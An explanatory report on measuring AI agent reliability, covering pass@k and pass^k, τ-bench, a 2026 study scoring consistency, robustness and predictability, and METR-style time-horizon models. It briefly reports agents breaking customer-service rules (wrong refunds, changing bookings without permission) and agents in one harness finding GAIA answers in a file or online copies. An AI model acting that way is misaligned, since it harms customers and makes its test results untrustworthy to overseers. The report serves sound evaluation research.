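# Reliability of AI Models: How Error Rates Change in a Year and What Unsupervised Use Requires

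## What reliability is, and how it differs from capability

An AI model's capability is what it can do on at least some attempts. Its reliability is how consistently it succeeds across repeated attempts and ordinary changes in conditions, and whether its failures are foreseeable and do limited harm. The distinction matters most when someone has seen a model do a job, such as settling a customer's refund request, and must decide whether to let it do that job unchecked. One correctly settled refund is proof of capability but only weak evidence of reliability, because a model that gets half of such requests right would also pass a single test half the time.

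### Models, agents and runs

The models in this report are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text and computer code. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such systems generate and compare several answers in a written "chain of thought" before giving a final one, and their results in mathematics and science improve when they have more computing time to do this. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a database, over many steps. According to the same report, the tasks that agents can automate are rapidly becoming more complex, while reliability "remains a bottleneck".

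A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them, and a run is one complete attempt at one task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives two cautions about what a run measures. First, an agent is a model plus the software that connects it to its tools (the harness, or scaffold), so a test of an agent always tests both. Second, the grader should check the state of the world after the run. If a flight-booking agent reports that it has booked a flight, for example, the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

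A language model can give different results on different runs of the same task because it picks each next word partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how large a part chance plays, but turning it down to zero does not remove all the variation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several remaining causes, including rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server. In an agent, a small difference early on can change every later step, so a single run, good or bad, is weak evidence of how reliable the agent is.

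### Counting successes

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of runs that succeed, averaged over the tasks. Two other measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal the success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

Pass@k is the older of the two and comes from research on code generation. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts and only one had to work. The measure suits programming because automatic tests can identify the working program. Chen and colleagues noted that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose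 the best of k attempts. Much of the gain disappears without the oracle. A further-trained version of Codex reached 77.5% when the tests were used to choose among 100 attempts, but 44.5% when the program chosen was the one to which the model gave the highest average probability. Pass@k therefore measures capability. It shows whether at least one attempt is right, which is of little use to a person who cannot tell which one.

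Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer gets one attempt and expects it to succeed. To estimate either measure, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. Then, writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n,

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the tester averages the results over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight runs at some task. Of the 28 possible pairs of runs, 15 consist of two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.54. Only one pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 0.96. (Squaring the observed rate of 0.75 would give 0.56 for pass^2. That shortcut comes out slightly too high on average.)

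### Two agents with the same average

A hypothetical firm receives ten kinds of customer request. Agent A always settles eight kinds correctly and never the other two. Agent B has a 0.8 probability of settling any of the ten correctly, independently on every attempt. Both have a success rate of 80%, so a benchmark that reports only the average would rank them equal.

The two agents' scores differ sharply over five runs. Agent A's pass@5 and pass^5 are both 0.80, because repeating a task doesn't change its result. For Agent B, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 0.9997, and pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. B is therefore almost perfect on pass@5, which measures capability, but far worse than A on pass^5, which measures reliability.

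A is the better worker if the firm can tell in advance which two kinds of task it gets wrong. The firm can then send those requests to a person and leave the other eight kinds to the agent, which handles them without error. With B, every request carries the same one-in-five risk, so the firm must either have a person check all of them or accept the errors. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about models of equal accuracy, noting that targeted debugging and guardrails are possible when a model fails on a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks, but not when its failures change from run to run.

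If the firm cannot tell in advance which tasks A will fail, A loses its advantage, because both agents mishandle a fifth of the requests. A is even slightly worse in one respect, since retrying a task it has failed never helps. A firm that can recognise a correct result and easily undo a wrong one might well prefer B and repeat each attempt until it works. Testing does help to find A's weak spots, because five runs of each task would show eight tasks that always succeed and two that always fail. But real requests vary more than ten fixed test tasks, so the firm has to work out what the failures have in common (refunds in a foreign currency, say) and then spot that feature in new requests.

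For a given success rate, and with independent runs, an agent like A has the highest possible pass^k and an agent like B the lowest. Real agents fall in between. *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use several tools in succession in realistic software products, reports an average success rate of 73.79% for its best model, Kimi-K3. An agent of type B with that average would have a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 40%; for type A both would be 74%. Kimi-K3 had a pass@3 of 87.62% and a pass^3 of 58.82%. So over three runs it solved about 59% of the tasks every time, failed about 12% every time, and succeeded only sometimes on the remaining 29%, where a successful demonstration would be misleading. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a similar gap, with a pass@3 of 82.97% and a pass^3 of 57.59%.

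The choice of measure can also affect how much difference a buyer sees between products. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) cites results from another test, APIFlow-Bench, in which scores spanned 44 percentage points when all five runs had to succeed, but only 7 when the best of the five counted.

### Two early measures: τ-bench and "4/4 reliability"

τ-bench, from June 2024, is a simulated customer-service desk. Its name is short for Tool-Agent-User, and Yao and colleagues built it at the company Sierra. The agent gets a policy document and a set of tools for reading and changing a database of orders or flight reservations. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. There were 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in the original version.

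In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent must make only one change to the database, the return of the bottle, and tell her the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues wrote each script so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one final state of the database. A program can then grade the run by comparing the final state with the correct one, however the conversation went. The simulated customer phrases things differently each time, so repeated runs also test how the agent handles small changes in wording.

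The best agent of the time, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in just over 60% of retail runs, and its pass^8 was below 25%. This was a poor result for anyone planning to let it run a service desk unsupervised. The agent was still some way from type B, because pass^8 would have been about 2% if every retail task had had the same 61% chance of success. GPT-4o nearly always got some tasks right, but there were many others on which it was less reliable.

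The grading errs in both directions. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could break a rule, for instance by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, and still pass. Rabanser and colleagues cite a later check that found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so some of the recorded failures were not the agent's fault.

OpenAI applied the same idea to single questions half a year later. On 5 December 2024 it introduced a more expensive tier of ChatGPT, as Metz reported in *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT* (2024). The tier included o1 pro mode, a version of the reasoning model o1 that spends more computing time on each answer. In *Introducing ChatGPT Pro*, OpenAI presented improved reliability as the new mode's main strength and measured it by "4/4 reliability", which counts a question as solved only if the model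 gets it right in all four attempts. The tests were a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), a set of PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming contests from the site Codeforces, where OpenAI entered the worst of four solutions each time. 4/4 reliability is the same measure as pass^4, and a model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly passes only about 66% of the time. The results were OpenAI's own, published on its launch page, and they covered exam questions, where a wrong answer has no practical consequences.

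### What repetition leaves out

An agent with a perfect pass^k could still fail if a customer rephrases the request or a database returns its dates in another format. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) criticises τ-bench for covering consistency but not altered conditions or faults in the tools. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four parts, measured by twelve metrics: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence is a guide to its success) and safety, by which they mean only that failures do limited damage. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that systems which act on the world or keep a memory also need testing for recoverability and governability.

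Reliability has no settled definition. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) notes that the term's meaning varies between industries. Classical engineering defines it more strictly, as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons why they could not simply adopt this definition. It is often unclear whether an agent has failed when it reaches the right result by an unsafe route. Nobody can list in advance the web pages and instructions that a general agent will encounter, so there is no fixed mix of demands over which to compute a failure rate. The software around the agent also keeps changing. A firm with one narrow job in mind faces an easier problem than the field as a whole, because it can specify what counts as a failure and record the requests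 it actually gets.

A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so its reliability would need no separate study. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current models are nowhere near that limit on realistic tasks. In *New Paper*, their summary for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. That range is a judgement, and the right figure must depend on how much harm an error would do. Separate study is less necessary for easy tasks, where a model may already be so accurate that the pattern of its few failures hardly matters.

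### Approved and unsupervised use

How much reliability a job requires depends heavily on whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. When a programmer reads a model's suggested code before accepting it, a bad suggestion wastes only a little time. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide adoption of coding assistants, despite their imperfect reliability, to this kind of review. In unsupervised use, the output takes effect before anyone has checked it. This is true even if someone audits the work later, since a manager who samples last week's refunds finds the mistakes after the money has gone. Rabanser and colleagues think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

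One example is Air Canada's chatbot. A customer asked it about reduced fares for a family funeral, and it told him he could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket, but the airline's policy ruled out refunds after travel, and the airline refused to pay. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer and ordered it to pay damages. An employee who read the reply before it was sent could have corrected it at no cost.

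### Two senses of a one-year horizon

Anyone deciding about unsupervised use also has to look ahead. "In a year" can mean two things, one of which is how much lower the error rates of next year's models will be. Rabanser and colleagues are cautious about this because they found only small gains in reliability over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more.

Reliability can also mean whether a test result is still valid twelve months later. In that time, databases move, interfaces change their formats, and the supplier may well replace the model itself. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend running the tests again at regular intervals. Anthropic advises developers to keep testing agents on tasks they have mastered, so that "Can we do this at all?" becomes "Can we still do this reliably?" Rapid progress makes it harder to keep the evidence current, because a firm that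 switches to a better model is left with test results for one it no longer uses.

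## Measuring reliability: repeated runs, reworded tasks and stated confidence

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Rabanser and colleagues measured their four parts of reliability in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models range from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in April and May 2026. The team concludes that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Some of its metrics support that conclusion better than others because of what they count.

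### Four questions from safety engineering

The four parts come from industries where a failure can kill people. Consistency means doing the same thing each time under the same conditions. Standards for flight software require deterministic behaviour, and a nuclear plant's safety systems must respond the same way, within a tight time limit, whenever they are needed. Robustness means continuing to work when conditions change, so aircraft equipment must pass tests for extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning.

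A system is predictable if its failures are of a known kind and it can detect when it is likely to fail. Nuclear risk analysts model thousands of ways a reactor could fail and estimate the probability of each. Aviation regulators aim for a safety level of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To assess safety, nuclear analysts estimate the radiation doses and health effects of accidents as well as their frequency.

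Rabanser and colleagues borrowed the questions but not the thresholds. Their scores run from 0 to 1, and they set no cutoff above which an agent is fit for unsupervised use. They tested ordinary variation and accidental faults, but not deliberate attacks.

### The tests, and why identical runs differ

The agents worked on two benchmarks. The first was a set of 165 GAIA questions for a general assistant, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. A program compares each answer with a stored one, and people typically get more than 90% right. The second was τ-bench's simulated airline desk, from which Rabanser and colleagues kept the 26 tasks that had passed a check for errors.

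According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. It then attempted five rewordings of each task and was also tested with altered data formats and with faults injected into its tools. After finishing a task, it rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

Wherever the supplier allowed it, the team set the temperature to zero, so the model always picked the highest-scoring next word. Results still varied, partly because computers round after every arithmetic operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6.

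A language model scores each candidate word by computing very long sums, which the processor splits up and adds in parallel. The split can depend on the batch size (the number of requests the server handles together), and therefore on how many other people are using the service. The resulting differences in the scores are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost tied. An agent may then search for a different phrase and end up with a different answer.

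An agent's environment also varies. Agents answer GAIA questions using the live web, where pages change, and in τ-bench another language model plays the customer. A low consistency score is therefore not always caused by the model, although a firm using the agent would face the same kinds of variation.

Users can't change the temperature of reasoning models, so these ran at their suppliers' default settings, and random word choice may have made their results vary more. The other models ran at a temperature of zero. Rabanser and colleagues warn that this may make them look more reliable than they would be in practice, because an agent may need a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy.

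### Consistency

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of its pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Outcome consistency is 1 minus the variance as a share of that maximum, which simplifies to

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. It is 1 if every run of a task ends the same way and 0 if half of them succeed. Agent A from the previous section, which always settles eight kinds of request and never the other two, scores 1.0. Agent B, which has a 0.8 chance on every request, scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. A gets full marks even for the two kinds of request it never settles, because the formula rewards constant failure as much as constant success.

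A tester doesn't know p and has to use the observed success rate instead, which makes B look steadier than it is. With five runs per task, B will succeed every time on about a third of its tasks, and each of those tasks will score 1. With n runs, the estimated score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/n on average. For B that is 0.64/5, or 0.128, which raises its expected score from 0.36 to about 0.49, while A's stays at 1.0.

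The study's February 2026 preprint used a different formula, and four readers independently found a mistake in it. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard, the old formula used a variance estimate designed for inferring a wider population from a small sample. With pass-or-fail data, this pushed the score for every task with mixed results below zero. The program then set those scores to zero, so four successes out of five scored the same as two out of five.

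The new formula describes the observed runs correctly, but it is not always a better guide to the agent's underlying behaviour. With five runs, the old formula would have given B about 0.33 on average, which is closer to the true 0.36 than 0.49 is. The correction can only raise scores. The team found the same general trend after applying it and adding newer models.

The study also measures whether an agent works the same way each time. One metric compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs, and another compares the order of the actions by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. A third covers resource use, such as money, time and tool calls. It divides the standard deviation of each by its mean, averages the results to get v, and scores the agent e^(−v). The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, action patterns and resources.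 The order of an agent's steps may matter a great deal to an auditor but probably doesn't matter much to a customer waiting for a refund.

### Rewording, reformatting and faults

The study measures robustness as a ratio:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions

Any ratio above 1 counts as 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one whose accuracy falls from 20% to 18%. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the ratio separately for reworded instructions, altered formats and faulty tools, then average the three results.

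OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, imitating hurried users with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. They were meant to keep the exact meaning, but one of the paper's own examples makes the question easier. The original asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The rewording mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. If many rewordings were easier like this, the score would understate how sensitive agents are to wording.

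The format changes affect data and tools. In τ-bench, for example, a field called "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", and a departure at "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM". Most models handled such changes well, but Rabanser and colleagues say they tested only a small part of the changes that can occur in real use.

Each tool call had a 0.2 probability of hitting a fault such as a timeout or server error. In the paper's pseudocode, the program that injects the faults retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with a chance of recovery of 0.3, then 0.5, then 0.7. All three retries fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.105. If the real program works this way, the agent sees an error in only about 2% of its calls, which may partly explain why most models scored close to 1.

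### Stated confidence

An agent's statement that it is 90% sure is useful if it helps a firm to decide which results to check. The study tests for two properties. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate. To measure it, the tester sorts results into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the results:

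calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate_b − mean confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of results in bin b, and N is the total. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, and guessing would give about 0.5.

An agent's stated confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing successes from failures, or the reverse. If an agent states 80% after every run and succeeds in 80% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which results are wrong. Another agent might state 60% after every success and 50% after every failure. Its confidence is badly calibrated, but a firm could use it to send all the failures, and only the failures, to a person.

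The Brier score covers both properties. If c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

and lower is better. The study reports 1 minus the calibration error and 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better throughout, and uses the latter alone as its overall predictability score. Better ways to estimate confidence exist, such as inspecting the model's internal values, but Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because ordinary customers of these suppliers cannot see inside the model.

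The predictability score depends partly on accuracy. An agent that reports 100% confidence on every task has a Brier score equal to its failure rate, so its predictability equals its accuracy. If such an agent became more accurate, its predictability would rise by the same amount, even though its stated confidence would still not distinguish its successes from its failures.

### Violations and the overall score

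To measure safety, GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for broken rules. On τ-bench these included charging or refunding the wrong amount, changing a booking without permission and failing to verify the customer's identity. The score is

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

with a severity of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.

A language model used as a judge makes errors of its own, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. The severity scale is also lenient. The judge grades errors from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe 6 to 8 as high, with exposed personal data as an example. But when the researchers convert these grades into weights, they count a 7 as only medium.

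Rabanser and colleagues define overall reliability as the simple average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They exclude safety because an average could hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still get a high score.

### What changed in 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, with similar results for all three suppliers. They suggest the gains may differ because τ-bench offers a limited set of actions, whereas there are many more ways to go wrong on the open web.

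The table compares the oldest model in the study with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The GAIA figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The τ-bench figures come from the same site's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page and the matching pages for *GPT-5.2* and *Claude 3 Haiku*. Higher is better in every column.

| Test and model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness | Overall reliability |
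|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| GAIA, GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GAIA, GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

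The best support for the team's conclusion is the comparison of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on GAIA. Accuracy nearly doubled, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. Overall reliability rose by 0.07, though mostly because GPT-5.2 had handled injected faults unusually badly.

Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a task in more ways. Reasoning models were more reliable on average than the others, but they gained less in reliability than in accuracy. They showed no significant advantage in predictability on GAIA or in consistency on τ-bench.

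Calibration improved markedly, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Older models often stated high confidence on tasks they then failed. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 consistently states less confidence than its results justify.

Results for discrimination, a model's ability to tell its successes from its failures, are less encouraging. On GAIA the newest models are no better at this than older ones, and some are worse. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench, as the table shows, but when Rabanser and colleagues set aside each agent's least confident results, accuracy for most models was no higher than if they had dropped results at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A firm that reviewed only the low-confidence cases from most of these models would therefore miss many of the errors.

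Rewording the tasks had little effect on τ-bench results but caused pronounced drops for several models on GAIA. An airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few valid actions to choose from, while a research agent that slightly misreads a question can end up on an entirely different search.

Rule violations became much rarer on τ-bench. Claude 3 Haiku followed all the rules in 36% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 94%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. The violations that did occur were only slightly less severe, averaging 0.7 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.6 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's average is above the weight for a medium violation, although Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate.

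### What wrong answer keys do to the scores

The faults in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks include contradictory policies, ambiguous descriptions and wrong answer keys, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for the full set. Rabanser and colleagues compared scores on all 50 tasks with scores on the 26 sound ones to see how such faults affect measured reliability.

Predictability fell most when the faulty tasks were included. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 67.7%, a calibration score of 0.81 and a discrimination score of 0.75. The leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*, which includes the faulty tasks, lists 51.6%, 0.68 and 0.62. On the same leaderboard, including those tasks lowers the predictability of OpenAI's o1 from 0.75 to 0.64.

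Faulty answer keys can make a perfectly calibrated agent appear overconfident. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on every task and is right on 90% of them, but a fifth of the answer keys wrongly reject correct results. Its measured accuracy drops to 72%, which is 18 percentage points below its stated confidence.

Faulty tasks do not necessarily lower consistency. If the answer key is wrong and an agent gives the right answer in all five runs, it is marked as failing all five, which still gives a consistency score of 1. An ambiguous task can lower consistency, though, because the agent may reasonably interpret it differently from one run to the next. GPT-5.2 (xhigh) had the same result in every run on 14 of the 26 sound tasks, but on only 8 of the 24 faulty ones. These counts are derived from the published scores, since the old formula defined outcome consistency as the share of tasks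 with the same result in every run. Across all the agents, removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy and nearly always raised predictability and safety, but it had no regular effect on consistency or robustness.

Errors in the answer key matter more as agents improve, because they will cause a growing share of the recorded failures. They would also make it practically impossible to prove a very low error rate.

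### How far the conclusion holds

Rabanser and colleagues chose their metrics before running the experiments, so they can't be accused of picking ones that would show slow progress. The choice still affects the result, making progress look slower in some ways and faster in others.

The consistency score barely reflects an improvement that a firm would care about. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy is 20.5% and GPT-5.5's is 79.5%, but their outcome consistency is similar, at 0.76 and 0.83. The accuracy figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks (78 runs) and cannot come from five (130 runs). If there were three, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks and GPT-5.5 on five. Claude 3 Haiku therefore succeeded in all three runs on at most three tasks, and GPT-5.5 on at least 18, which is a rise in pass^3 from at most 12% to at least 69%. The consistency score changes little because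 most tasks went from constant failure to constant success, and it counts both as consistent.

The predictability score has the opposite flaw, because higher accuracy alone can raise it. Between the same two models it rose from 0.38 to 0.84 on τ-bench, which accounts for more than four fifths of the gain in overall reliability there. If both models had stated 100% confidence after every run, it would have risen even more, from 0.205 to 0.795. GPT-5.5's score is also barely above the 0.837 that an equally accurate agent would get by stating 79.5% confidence after every run. A model that stated high confidence in its correct results and low confidence in its wrong ones would score far higher.

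Whether reliability improved "slowly" also depends on the scale. Claude 3 Haiku already scored about 0.7 for reliability, which left little room to rise. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5's distance from a perfect reliability score is 63% smaller than Claude 3 Haiku's, and its failure rate is 74% lower, so reliability lags, but not by much. On GAIA the lag is clear, with reductions of 32% and 57%. In their essay on the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues point out that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years. They reject that forecast because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%, which is plausible, but their data do not test it.

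An equally weighted average can hide changes in opposite directions. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores lower than Claude 3 Haiku on overall consistency (0.61 against 0.71) but much higher on predictability (0.80 against 0.49). The average shows a modest gain, but a firm that needs every customer to get the same treatment might see a decline, while one that relies on stated confidence would see a large improvement.

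Another limitation is that Rabanser and colleagues ran each benchmark with only one harness, and the choice of harness can greatly affect accuracy. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5* page lists 77.78% for the model in Anthropic's Claude Code. The leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists 33.33% for it in the general-purpose harness that Rabanser and colleagues used for GAIA. They plan to repeat their tests with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Until then, it is hard to know how much of the inconsistency on GAIA comes from the models.

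That harness also had faults, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Agents could find the correct answers in a file or look them up in online copies of GAIA, and missing software made them fail every task that used one type of spreadsheet. Both problems probably made agents look more consistent than they were, because an agent passes every time if it copies the answer and fails every time if it can't open the file. The team fixed both for the final version.

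The study's general claim, that higher accuracy doesn't automatically mean higher reliability, is well supported for open-ended work like GAIA. The evidence is much weaker for structured work like τ-bench, because 26 tasks are too few to measure small changes (each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy) and the recent models are far more likely to succeed every time they repeat a task.

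### Two objections

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that capable enough models need no separate reliability test. They reply that current models fall short and will continue to, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. They add that an agent can be highly accurate on a benchmark and still do badly when the input changes a little.

The point about harder benchmarks is valid for researchers but not for a firm with a fixed job, such as handling refund requests, which does not get harder when a new test is published. Rising accuracy on such a job also forces consistency up. For an average success rate a, outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. At 99%, agents like A and B would be almost indistinguishable on this metric. The objection is therefore right about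 consistency in jobs that models have nearly mastered, but wrong about the severity of failures, because the remaining 1% could be misspelt names or deleted databases. It is also wrong about robustness, unless the 99% was measured on tasks that include the odd phrasings and altered formats the agent will meet at work.

The other objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A tool for brainstorming should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that can take several routes to a goal may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and say users can reweight the metrics or leave out those that do not suit them.

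This answer is sensible for anyone choosing an agent, but it weakens the overall score, because a third of the consistency component depends on the agent taking the same steps each time, which the team considers optional. The separate metrics are more useful than the average. For instance, a firm automating refunds could ignore the order of steps and look at outcome consistency, discrimination and the rate of wrong payments.

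## How errors add up over long tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability q, whatever happened earlier, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It completes n steps with probability

qⁿ

If q is 99%, the agent finishes ten steps about 90% of the time, 69 steps about half the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. A person who watched it do one step at a time would hardly ever see it fail. Solving for n gives the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate s:

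n = ln(s) / ln(q)

An agent needs a per-step success rate, q, of about 99.99%, or one error in 10,000 steps, to complete a 100-step task 99% of the time.

The formula assumes that the error rate never changes, that one step has no effect on the next and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents can violate all three assumptions, sometimes in ways that make them more reliable.

### The half-life model

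Few real tasks divide into equal steps, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Its suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model usually attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a curve of success against task length to find the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the curve predicts a given success rate, such as 50%. A 50% horizon of 16 hours means that the agent has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person 16 hours. It doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for 16 hours, since it will usually finish such a task much sooner.

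The simplest explanation of such curves is a constant hazard rate, as Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error per unit of task length, given that none has happened yet. If it is constant, success falls off exponentially, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life:

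success(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

horizon(p) = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is then 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 times, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times, or about 1/69. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

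The half-life model is a version of the qⁿ model that uses continuous time instead of separate steps. It treats a 60-minute task as six 10-minute tasks in a row, all of which must succeed. Ord found that it fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per AI model instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The second is 0.25 times the first, and the half-life model predicts 0.32, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were bad at recovering from mistakes.

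### METR's curve and the 99% horizon

METR uses a logistic curve, which has a slope β as well as the 50% horizon h:

success(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

horizon(p) = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Success drops more sharply around h when β is larger. The term in brackets is 1 for a 50% success rate, 1/4 for 80% and 1/99 for 99%.

If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, the 80% horizon is 0.194 of the 50% horizon. So (1/4)^(1/β) must equal 0.194, which makes β about 0.85. The 99% horizon is then 960 minutes × (1/99)^(1/β), or about 4 minutes. The half-life model, given the same 16 hours, predicts about 14 minutes. Sixteen hours is roughly the upper limit of what METR can measure. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter article, reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit, with a warning from METR about noise.

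| Success rate | Half-life model | Logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 11 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 4 min |
| 99.9% | 1 min 23 s | 16 s |

In both the half-life and logistic models, an agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person a few minutes. To reach 99% on 16-hour tasks, the task length it can complete half the time would have to double about six times in the half-life model, or nearly eight times in the logistic model.

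The figures for 99% and above are extrapolations, and METR's data aren't enough to determine which curve is right in that range. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR, says that horizons at 99% "cannot be fit at all" without much larger and better benchmarks. Measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

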